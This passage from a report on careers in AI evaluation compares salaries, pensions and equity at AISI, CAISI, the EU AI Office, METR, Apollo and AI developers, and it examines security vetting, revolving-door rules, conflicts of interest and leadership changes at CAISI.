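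Most technical offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, including the allowance. AISI's adverts call this total "take-home salary", but it is pay before tax. The last column below applies AISI's pension rate to the base salary at each level.

| Level | Total pay | Base | Allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,545 |
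| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,613 |

At the bottom of Level 5, for example, AISI pays £105,000 and contributes 28.97% of £61,620, or £17,851, to the pension, for a total of £122,851. A promotion from Level 6 to Level 7 raises pay by £10,000 to £20,000 but doesn't change the pension contribution, because the base used to calculate it stays the same.

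These base salaries are recent. In the undated Research Scientist advert mentioned earlier, AISI gave the Level 5 base as £55,805, which produces a pension contribution of £16,167. By June 2026, AISI was advertising a base £5,815 higher with the same total, so it had moved that amount from the allowance into the base. New recruits got no extra pay from this, but their pension contribution rose by £1,685.

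One figure in the undated advert also conflicts with the rule. The advert gives the employer's contribution on an £85,000 salary as £24,624, which is 28.97% of the full salary. The Level 4 base in the same advert was £42,495, and 28.97% of that is £12,311.

The pension contribution applies to base salary only. The AI Security Institute (AISI) states this on its careers page and in its June and September adverts, and had already stated it in February 2026, when the older base salaries still applied. The larger figure probably comes from a standard civil service form that multiplies the whole advertised salary by the contribution rate. A candidate can check this by asking AISI to confirm her pensionable salary in writing.

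The distinction affects the main civil service pension, which depends on pensionable pay. The pension is a defined benefit scheme, which promises an income for life, so the employer's contribution does not build up in a personal pot. Each year of work adds 2.32% of that year's pensionable pay to the annual pension. On a base of £61,620, a year at AISI adds about £1,430, before later increases for inflation. If the whole £105,000 were pensionable, it would add £2,436.

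Newcomers may have little room to negotiate. According to the undated advert, new entrants should expect the minimum of the pay band, although AISI also says it bases salaries on role and experience. People on secondment from another employer may receive different benefits.

### Federal pay limits in the United States

Federal law limits what CAISI can pay. Ordinary federal salaries, including the supplement for working in an expensive city, can't exceed the rate for Level IV of the Executive Schedule, a pay scale for senior officials. In 2026 that rate was $197,200. CAISI's parent agency uses its own pay bands instead of the standard federal grades, but the same cap generally applies.

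Several exceptions exist for people with scarce skills. Some senior scientific posts have a higher ceiling. With special approval, an agency can also pay up to Level I ($253,100 in 2026) for a post that is critical to its work and requires very high expertise. This is still about $32,000 less than METR's minimum for evaluators.

Agencies can also repay part of an employee's student loans and offer recruitment bonuses, normally up to 25% of annual base pay for each year the recruit agrees to serve, for up to four years. A researcher at a university or an eligible nonprofit can avoid the pay ceiling by joining a federal agency on temporary assignment while staying on the home employer's payroll. Employees of AI companies do not qualify for these assignments.

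### Grades and tax at the EU AI Office

The European Commission pays staff at its AI Office on a published scale of grades and steps. Technical specialists often join as contract agents in Function Group IV, the highest of the four groups for contract staff. Permanent officials in graduate-level jobs and many temporary staff have AD grades, which run from AD 5 for new starters to AD 16 for the most senior managers. If an advert gives only a grade, candidates can look up the current scale and ask which step their experience would earn.

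EU staff pay no national income tax on their EU salaries. They instead pay a tax to the EU, at rates rising from 8% to 45% on successive slices of income. Those who move to Belgium for the job usually also receive an expatriation allowance, which is 16% of the combined total of basic pay and certain family allowances. On a hypothetical basic salary of €6,000 a month with no family allowances, that adds €960. Gross salaries in Brussels and London are therefore hard to compare, and candidates would do better to compare pay after tax.

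### Whether public-interest work means low pay

METR says on its careers page that its base salaries are competitive with those of the top AI companies, and the 2026 adverts largely support this. METR's minimum for evaluators is higher than Google DeepMind's maximum for risk assessment engineers, and METR's maximum is higher than the top salary in all three OpenAI adverts. Anthropic's minimum is about 12% higher than METR's and its maximum 69% higher, although METR is open to paying "much higher" than its stated range for very experienced and exceptional researchers.

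METR also matches employees' retirement contributions in full, up to 8% of salary, which is worth $22,844 a year at the bottom of the range. US tax law limited most employees' own contributions to $24,500 in 2026, so the match can't be much larger on higher salaries. The match may not narrow the pay gap between METR and the developers, because they may offer similar schemes.

Some nonprofit evaluators pay researchers well. The idea that their staff must accept low pay may date from a time when it was closer to the truth. In April 2025, METR offered researchers $158,000 to $276,000. By March 2026, both ends of that range had risen by more than 80%, putting the new minimum above the old maximum. Transluce pays similar salaries, and in June 2026 it listed a range of $250,000 to $500,000 for its *Research Scientist/Research Engineer* post. Both nonprofits recruit in the San Francisco Bay Area,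 where they compete with AI developers for the same people. Nonprofits that are based elsewhere or have less money may pay much less.

The claim still holds for government. Apollo Research converts £200,000 to $270,000, or $1.35 to the pound. At that rate, AISI's top salary of £145,000 is worth about $196,000, well below METR's minimum. But pay is generally lower in London than in San Francisco, so Apollo, which has a London office, is a fairer comparison.

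AISI's Level 5 salary starts at £105,000, slightly above Apollo's minimum, so a fairly experienced evaluator could earn about the same at either, and AISI would probably offer the better pension. The most senior people give up far more salary to work for the government, as AISI's Level 7 salary is £55,000 below Apollo's maximum. Apollo's staff also receive equity.

### What the shares may be worth

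Google's shares are the easiest to value because its parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded. Google calls its share grants discretionary and does not give their size. At the bottom of the risk assessment engineer's range, base pay and a full 15% bonus come to $200,100, so Google would have to add $85,000 a year in shares to match METR's minimum salary. At the top, base pay and bonus come to $290,950, and matching METR's maximum would take $212,000 a year in shares.

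Stock pay at Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to value because their shares don't trade on a stock market. The latest price is usually what investors paid in the most recent funding round, or what buyers paid when the company last let employees sell. Employees may have to wait for the company to arrange another sale before they can sell, and their shares may carry weaker rights than investors' shares.

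The pay gap between these developers and METR depends on seniority and the share price. As a hypothetical example, suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each give shares worth $200,000 a year at the latest price to an evaluator at the bottom of the advertised salary range, and shares worth $800,000 a year to one at the top. The table shows how much more each developer would pay than METR, using the developers' salaries from the first table.

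| Value of the shares | OpenAI, bottom of range | OpenAI, top of range | Anthropic, bottom of range | Anthropic, top of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $94,000 | −$3,000 | $34,000 | $347,000 |
| After a 60% fall | $174,000 | $317,000 | $114,000 | $667,000 |
| Latest price | $294,000 | $797,000 | $234,000 | $1,147,000 |

On these assumptions, equity makes up 68% of the pay gap between METR and OpenAI at the bottom of the range and all of it at the top. For Anthropic, equity's share of the gap falls from 85% at the bottom to 70% at the top, because Anthropic's highest salaries are much higher than METR's. If the shares became worthless, a top OpenAI researcher would have earned slightly less than at METR, while a top Anthropic researcher would still have earned far more.

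An evaluator near the bottom of the range can move from Anthropic to METR without losing much salary. For someone near the top of OpenAI's range, almost all of the financial cost of choosing METR is the lost shares. Neither conclusion depends on the invented share grants, although the exact amounts do.

Equity also matters more for leaders. In December, Shibu (2025) reported in *OpenAI Is Prepared to Pay Someone $555,000* that OpenAI offered a base of $555,000 plus equity for its Head of Preparedness. That base is only 11% above the top salary in OpenAI's Agent Safety advert, although the head is responsible for a whole programme of tests. Any large difference in total pay between the two jobs would have to come from equity or bonuses.

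The risk of equity pay depends on its form. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. If that price is $100 and the share is worth $250, using the option brings a profit of $150. If the share first falls 60%, to $100, there is no profit. An employee who had been given shares instead would still have 40% of their value.

Equity usually vests, meaning that the employee comes to own it in stages, often over four years. Under an even four-year schedule, someone who leaves after one year keeps about a quarter of the grant. The company normally fixes the number of shares or options at the start, so if the share price doubles after an evaluator joins, each year's shares are worth twice as much. A colleague who joins later to do the same work may receive far less.

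One way to compare offers is to weight the outcomes by how likely they seem. An applicant might think there is a 50% chance that the shares keep their latest price, a 30% chance that they fall by 60%, and a 20% chance that they become worthless. She should then value them at

0.5 × 100% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.2 × 0% = 62%

of the latest price, so a grant of $200,000 a year counts as $124,000. A cautious applicant would count it for less, since a crisis at the company could cost her both her job and her savings. She should also allow for tax, and for a possible later move to an employer that bars evaluators from holding developers' shares.

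### What adverts cannot show

Adverts show what employers are prepared to pay, but not what successful candidates receive. Visa filings sometimes help, because American employers who sponsor certain foreign workers must report those workers' pay to the Department of Labor. Ellis' *Transluce H1B Salaries* (2026), which compiles these filings, lists two research engineer positions in 2025, both at $250,000, the bottom of the range Transluce advertised for researchers in 2026. Two positions are too few to establish what Transluce usually pays, and its salaries may have risen since, but the two filings are a reason not to assume that an offer will fall in the middle of the advertised range.

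Converted salaries can also mislead. In June, Apollo converted its £100,000 minimum to $135,000. In August, it listed the minimum for *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)* as £100,000 or about $150,000, but still converted £200,000 to $270,000. Apollo may pay its San Francisco staff more at the lower end, or it may have rounded carelessly. Applicants can avoid this ambiguity by asking for the range in the currency and city where they would work.

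Applicants also can't learn from most adverts how often the employer raises salaries, whether bonuses usually reach their target, whether it grants more shares after the first year, or how many hours people work. An evaluator who earns 20% more for working 30% longer is paid less per hour. METR and Apollo offer unlimited holiday, but an applicant would learn more by asking how many days people on the team took last year.

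A published salary range does not mean the employer is hiring, either. In November 2026, AISI's careers page still explained how technical salaries work but listed no open technical posts.

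## Moving between government, evaluators and AI companies

Many of the best-known people in AI evaluation have worked in more than one sector. Governments screen recruits for nationality and security, and restrict what they may do after leaving. Nonprofits and AI companies set fewer formal conditions, so a researcher can move between them within weeks, sometimes while still owning shares in a company she will evaluate.

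### Getting into government

The UK institute, AISI, is unusually open to foreigners. It can hire almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsors visas. For non-technical posts, applicants need Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain, EU settled status or another status that meets civil service rules. An American may therefore be eligible for an engineering job but not a policy one. Xander Davies, an American who went to AISI after Harvard, leads one of its red teams, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

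Security vetting is harder for people new to the UK because the Counter Terrorism Check and Security Clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence there. Developed Vetting, the highest of the three levels AISI lists, usually requires ten or more. Not every role needs vetting, and AISI states the requirement in each advert. Applicants can ask whether they may start before their clearance comes through, and which parts of the job they couldn't do without it.

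American agencies generally hire only US citizens. They can make exceptions when they can't find a qualified citizen, but security clearances almost always require citizenship. A permanent resident who could run METR's evaluations usually couldn't take a similar job at CAISI. The US has no fixed residence rule like Britain's, but applicants for higher clearances have to account for roughly the past ten years, and long periods abroad can slow the checks.

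The European Commission normally requires its staff to be citizens of an EU country, to know one official EU language thoroughly and to have a satisfactory knowledge of another. Staff who need a security clearance get it through their own country's authorities. People without EU citizenship can still do some of the AI Office's technical work by joining one of its contractors, such as METR.

### Fixed-term posts and secondments

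Governments hire many specialists temporarily. American agencies typically offer term appointments of up to four years. Researchers who stay on the payroll of a university or nonprofit can usually join for two years, with a possible extension to four. Contract agents hired by the European Commission for temporary needs can stay for at most six years. A fixed term suits people who want to try public service without giving up another career, but they may be looking for their next job while still assessing the companies most likely to hire them.

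On a secondment, a worker joins another organisation temporarily but stays employed by her own. She can keep her old salary and return to a job she knows. A secondee to government is less independent, because her permanent employer may have an interest in what she does there.

openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* describes an extreme case. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consulting firm, hired the senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then seconded that person straight back to the same job. The job was in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which AISI is part of. Faculty, the company now evaluating Anthropic, also placed an employee in the department.

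openDemocracy calls the arrangement a potential loophole in the rules on leaving government. Those rules explicitly cover permanent and fixed-term civil servants, special advisers, and civil servants on secondment elsewhere. The list doesn't mention people whom an outside employer seconds into government. Before accepting a secondment, an evaluator would be wise to ask whether she will assess her permanent employer's clients, and who will decide on her next promotion.

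### Leaving government

The British government can delay or restrict a former official's next job. The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, updated in October 2025, apply to most civil servants for one year after they leave and to senior ones for two. AISI's highest technical base salary, £74,605, is below the usual minimum for the Senior Civil Service, so most of its technical staff probably fall under the one-year rule. Departments can extend the one year to two in exceptional cases.

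Below the most senior grades, people have to apply for permission only if they meet at least one of seven conditions. An evaluator moving to a developer would often meet at least two, because she has probably had official dealings with the company in her last two years in government and may have seen commercially sensitive information about its competitors. A tester who has worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might therefore need permission to join any of the three.

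A Crown servant who needs permission to take an outside job must not accept or announce it until she gets that permission. Her department can approve the job unconditionally, bar her from certain work or from lobbying, or impose a waiting period, and any conditions must end within two years of her departure. The guidance to the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* also lets a department advise that a job is unsuitable if no condition would protect the sensitive information she has seen. Returning to a former profession counts in an applicant's favour, which helps people who came from industry. Someone who leaves to become an independent consultant must seek advice about every new client.

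American law restricts what former officials can do for a new employer more than where they can work. A CAISI tester could join OpenAI the day after leaving, but she could never represent the company to the federal government about a specific evaluation she had worked on. She could still help colleagues prepare to discuss it with officials, as long as she kept government secrets.

| Who leaves | How long the limits last | Main limits |
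|---|---|---|
| UK civil servant below the senior grades | One year, exceptionally two | Needs permission if one of the seven conditions applies |
| UK senior civil servant, lower two senior grades | Two years | The same, and the department publishes a summary of its decision |
| UK director general or permanent secretary | Two years | Needs permission for any new post and normally can't lobby; permanent secretaries usually wait at least three months |
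| US federal employee | Permanent for specific matters she worked on, two years for others under her responsibility in her final year | Can't represent others to the government on those matters |
| US senior employee | A further limit of one year | Can't lobby her former agency for others |
| EU official | Two years | Must declare new work, which the institution can forbid or restrict if it conflicts with the EU's interests |

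American officials also face limits before they leave. A government tester who is negotiating for a job with a developer commits a crime if she keeps working on a matter that would affect the developer's finances. Officials hired from industry normally can't work on specific matters involving their former employer for a year, unless the agency decides otherwise. This protects against favouritism but keeps them from working on the company they know best.

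In some published cases, the British government has placed mild restrictions on officials leaving for AI companies. DSIT records that James Lowe, its head of AI engineering, left on 1 December 2025 and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day. The department told him not to use privileged information and, while still in government, to stay out of commercial discussions that could involve Anthropic. Daisy McGregor, who worked on international AI policy, left on 28 February 2025 and started at Anthropic on 18 March. DSIT removed her from live policy discussions immediately, barred her from dealing with the government for three months and limited her lobbying for a year, but she could still work on an agreement between Anthropic and the government. DSIT's records do not show that either official worked at AISI.

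In June 2026, the Civil Service Commission, which now vets the most senior applicants, opened a public consultation on changing these rules (Markson, *Civil Service Commission launches consultation on changes to revolving-doors rules*, 2026).

### Shares in an evaluated company

An evaluator who owns shares in a developer loses money if her findings lower their price. If she holds $500,000 of shares and publishes an alarming report that cuts the price by 5%, she loses $25,000. She may publish it anyway, but readers can't check whether the money influenced a borderline judgement. US rules bar the accountants working on a listed company's audit, and their close family, from owning any of its shares.

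An evaluator who owns OpenAI shares could profit from a damaging report about Anthropic, even if she is barred from evaluating OpenAI. To remove the conflict, she would have to sell the shares or also avoid evaluating OpenAI's close competitors, which would leave her little frontier work.

Shares in private AI developers are hard to sell, and American law makes them a particular problem for federal recruits. Officials can generally work on a matter if they hold no more than $15,000 of publicly traded shares in the companies it affects, but this exemption does not cover shares in private companies. A recruit with shares in OpenAI or Anthropic would need to sell them, get a waiver or stay out of matters that affect the company. The government can let officials who have to sell postpone the capital gains tax.

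AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the evaluators' September letter, covers organisations more clearly than individuals. Its signatories want developers not to own or govern embedded evaluators, and evaluators not to accept payments or rewards that depend on their findings. An employee's shares in the developer come close to such a reward, so an evaluation organisation that follows the letter would be sensible to ban them or exclude shareholders from the work.

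Disclosure is a weaker safeguard. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be required to disclose their financial relationships. Britain already requires disclosure from some public appointees, including Ian Hogarth, a former chair of AISI, and DSIT has published his interests. Disclosure helps readers decide which findings to examine more carefully, but it doesn't remove the incentive.

### Working for more than one developer

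According to Reuters, one measure under discussion in October 2026 would have barred embedded evaluators from working at two developers at once. If the bar had applied to whole organisations, METR would have had to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had announced work with METR by mid-November, so neither seems to have insisted on an organisation-wide bar. METR can satisfy a bar on individuals by using separate teams, but this takes up a large share of a small employer's staff. The six people at Anthropic are equivalent to about a quarter of the technical staff listed on METR's website, and a second team of that size would bring the share to nearly half.

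A long placement gives an evaluator deep knowledge of one company's systems, but she loses the chance to compare developers, which is one of the main things an outsider can offer. Most of what she learns is also confidential. She could make this less limiting by agreeing in advance when the confidentiality restriction ends and which general methods she may use elsewhere.

### What a waiting period would cost and protect

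Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit roles, in either direction. These could cost workers a lot. For example, a developer might offer $600,000 a year, including shares, to an evaluator who earns $300,000. Over four years, the evaluator would earn $1.2 million by staying and $2.4 million by moving immediately.

| Unpaid wait | Earnings over four years | Gain from moving |
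|---|---|---|
| None | $2.4 million | $1.2 million |
| Six months | $2.1 million | $0.9 million |
| One year | $1.8 million | $0.6 million |
| Two years | $1.2 million | None |

A six-month wait therefore costs her $300,000, but that is only a quarter of her financial gain from taking the job. A two-year wait would wipe out the whole gain over this period, and she would return to a field that had changed greatly. If her old employer paid her salary during a six-month wait, she would lose $150,000, and a charity or the taxpayer would pay the other $150,000. British departments should first try to find other work for officials who have to wait, and can consider paying them if there is none.

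A waiting period between jobs would benefit the public in two ways. Confidential information loses value over time, so a new hire would have fewer useful secrets to share, and developers may then be willing to show evaluators more. A company would also find it harder to reward a lenient reviewer with a job soon after the review. But a six-month wait would do little to protect knowledge of an important training method, and a company willing to wait could hold the job open.

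Private evaluators may struggle to make departing staff wait before joining an AI developer. California, where METR and Transluce are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor or client after they leave. Financial auditing has a rule that avoids this problem. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting firm can't audit a listed company if one of the company's top financial executives worked on its audit for the firm during the previous year. The executive can take the job, but the company has to find another auditor. A similar rule for AI would put most of the burden on the developer, which is best able to bear it.

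### Careers that crossed sectors

Geoffrey Irving has moved from AI companies to government and then to a nonprofit. A biography of him from LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit, lists a project he co-led at Google Brain and teams he led at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Reflections on AISI*, a 2026 post, Irving wrote that he had left DeepMind for AISI in December 2023 and started there in April 2024. He was research director and later chief scientist. He announced that he would leave AISI for family reasons, return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit for alignment research, while continuing to advise AISI.

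Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. He was also head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where his job included designing and conducting tests of frontier models (NIST, *Paul Christiano*). In September 2026, he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's full findings about OpenAI.

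Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at CAISI but will take no part in OpenAI matters or in any model evaluations. The separation is strict and sensible because his position at OpenAI could also bias his judgement of its rivals, but the government loses his help with evaluation, the work he originally joined to do. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

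Jade Leung was OpenAI's governance lead before she moved to AISI and became its chief technology officer. In August 2025, she also became the prime minister's AI adviser and divided her time between the two jobs, according to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025). She was appointed AISI's vice-chair on 23 September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

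Her predecessor as adviser, Matt Clifford, later took a role at Anthropic while chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder. He resigned as chair on 7 September 2026, after an MP raised a possible conflict of interest, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Clifford said he did not want the new job to distract from the agency's work.

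Some people move directly from a developer to an evaluator. Miles Brundage left OpenAI and founded AVERI, which he still led in September 2026. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR around late August 2026. DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) reproduces a post in which he said he had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports that he gave the risks of superintelligent AI as his reason.

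All these people are prominent enough to attract announcements or press coverage, so their careers may differ from those of ordinary evaluators. British departments publish decisions only about senior civil servants, so a junior AISI tester could join a developer without any public notice.

### Does the hope of a later job soften judgement?

People who move into evaluation from other organizations bring knowledge that evaluators can't easily get otherwise. Someone who has worked at an AI company knows which records a training run produces and which safeguards engineers tend to bypass. AISI has hired from technology companies, intelligence agencies and universities.

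Changing employers can also change people's views. Irving had believed that most of the safety research he cared about should happen inside AI companies, but after two years at AISI he called that "a bad take". He thought company researchers pursued a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. Fewer people would notice such blind spots if evaluators and developers never exchanged staff.

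The opposing worry is that an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer will avoid offending it. Research on other industries supports both sides. DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015) studied lawyers who brought civil cases for the US Securities and Exchange Commission. On average, those who later left for private law firms were associated with tougher enforcement, which is consistent with showing their skill to future employers. By contrast, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that credit-rating analysts who went to work for companies they had rated gave those companies more favourable ratings shortly before moving.

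The difference probably comes from what the new employer wanted. A law firm that defends companies gains from hiring a formidable prosecutor, whereas a company that needs a good rating gains directly from a generous analyst. AI evaluators are more like the analyst, because the few frontier developers they evaluate are also among the field's best-paying employers. But developers also hire people to find flaws in their models, so a tester who exposes an embarrassing weakness may improve her job prospects.

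The risk also varies with the task, since a tester who counts successful hacks has less room for leniency than a reviewer who decides whether a disagreement with a risk report is "significant" or "critical". The evidence therefore supports narrow restrictions better than a general ban on moving. Rules could require evaluators to disclose job discussions with a developer immediately and stop work on that developer, and require lead reviewers to wait before joining a company they had just assessed. Keeping a junior engineer out of the industry for two years would offer little protection and discourage good people from becoming evaluators.

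### Political change and the American center

Political decisions can also change what government evaluators work on. On 3 June 2025, the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Verge reported that the department was moving its focus from overall safety to national security risks and preventing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. A specialist in hacking tests could probably have kept doing much the same work, but someone who had joined to study broader social harms would have had good reason to look for another job.

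In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director of CAISI, but replaced him within days. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote in a letter to the commerce secretary that Burns "was ousted just four days into his tenure". According to Mitchell (2026), Burns was still completing paperwork and introductions when the department decided to replace him.

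The reason for Burns's departure is also uncertain. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, cites a Washington Post report that he had to leave after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* notes that officials gave no detailed public explanation. If the Post is right, experience at an AI developer can disqualify candidates for political reasons even when it makes them technically stronger, and recusing themselves or selling shares would not help.

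Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the director of NIST took over temporarily. In his letter of 13 August, Khanna complained that CAISI still had no permanent head and asked about press reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments of models. Khanna is an opposition politician, and his letter doesn't prove those reports. An evaluator who needs published work for her next application still has reason to ask how much the team has released recently.

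Technical staff don't necessarily lose their jobs when an agency's leadership is unstable. Christiano worked at the institute and then at CAISI under two administrations. New federal employees are at greater risk because they usually spend one or two years on probation or in a similar trial period, when they have few rights to appeal against dismissal.

The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the British institute, AISI, had about 100 employees and £360 million of government backing, while CAISI would receive about $10 million that year. The British figure may cover several years, so the annual gap may be smaller than it looks. A foreign evaluator at AISI may also lose her right to stay in Britain if she loses her job. In both Britain and the United States, a sponsored worker who loses her job often has only about 60 days to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave.
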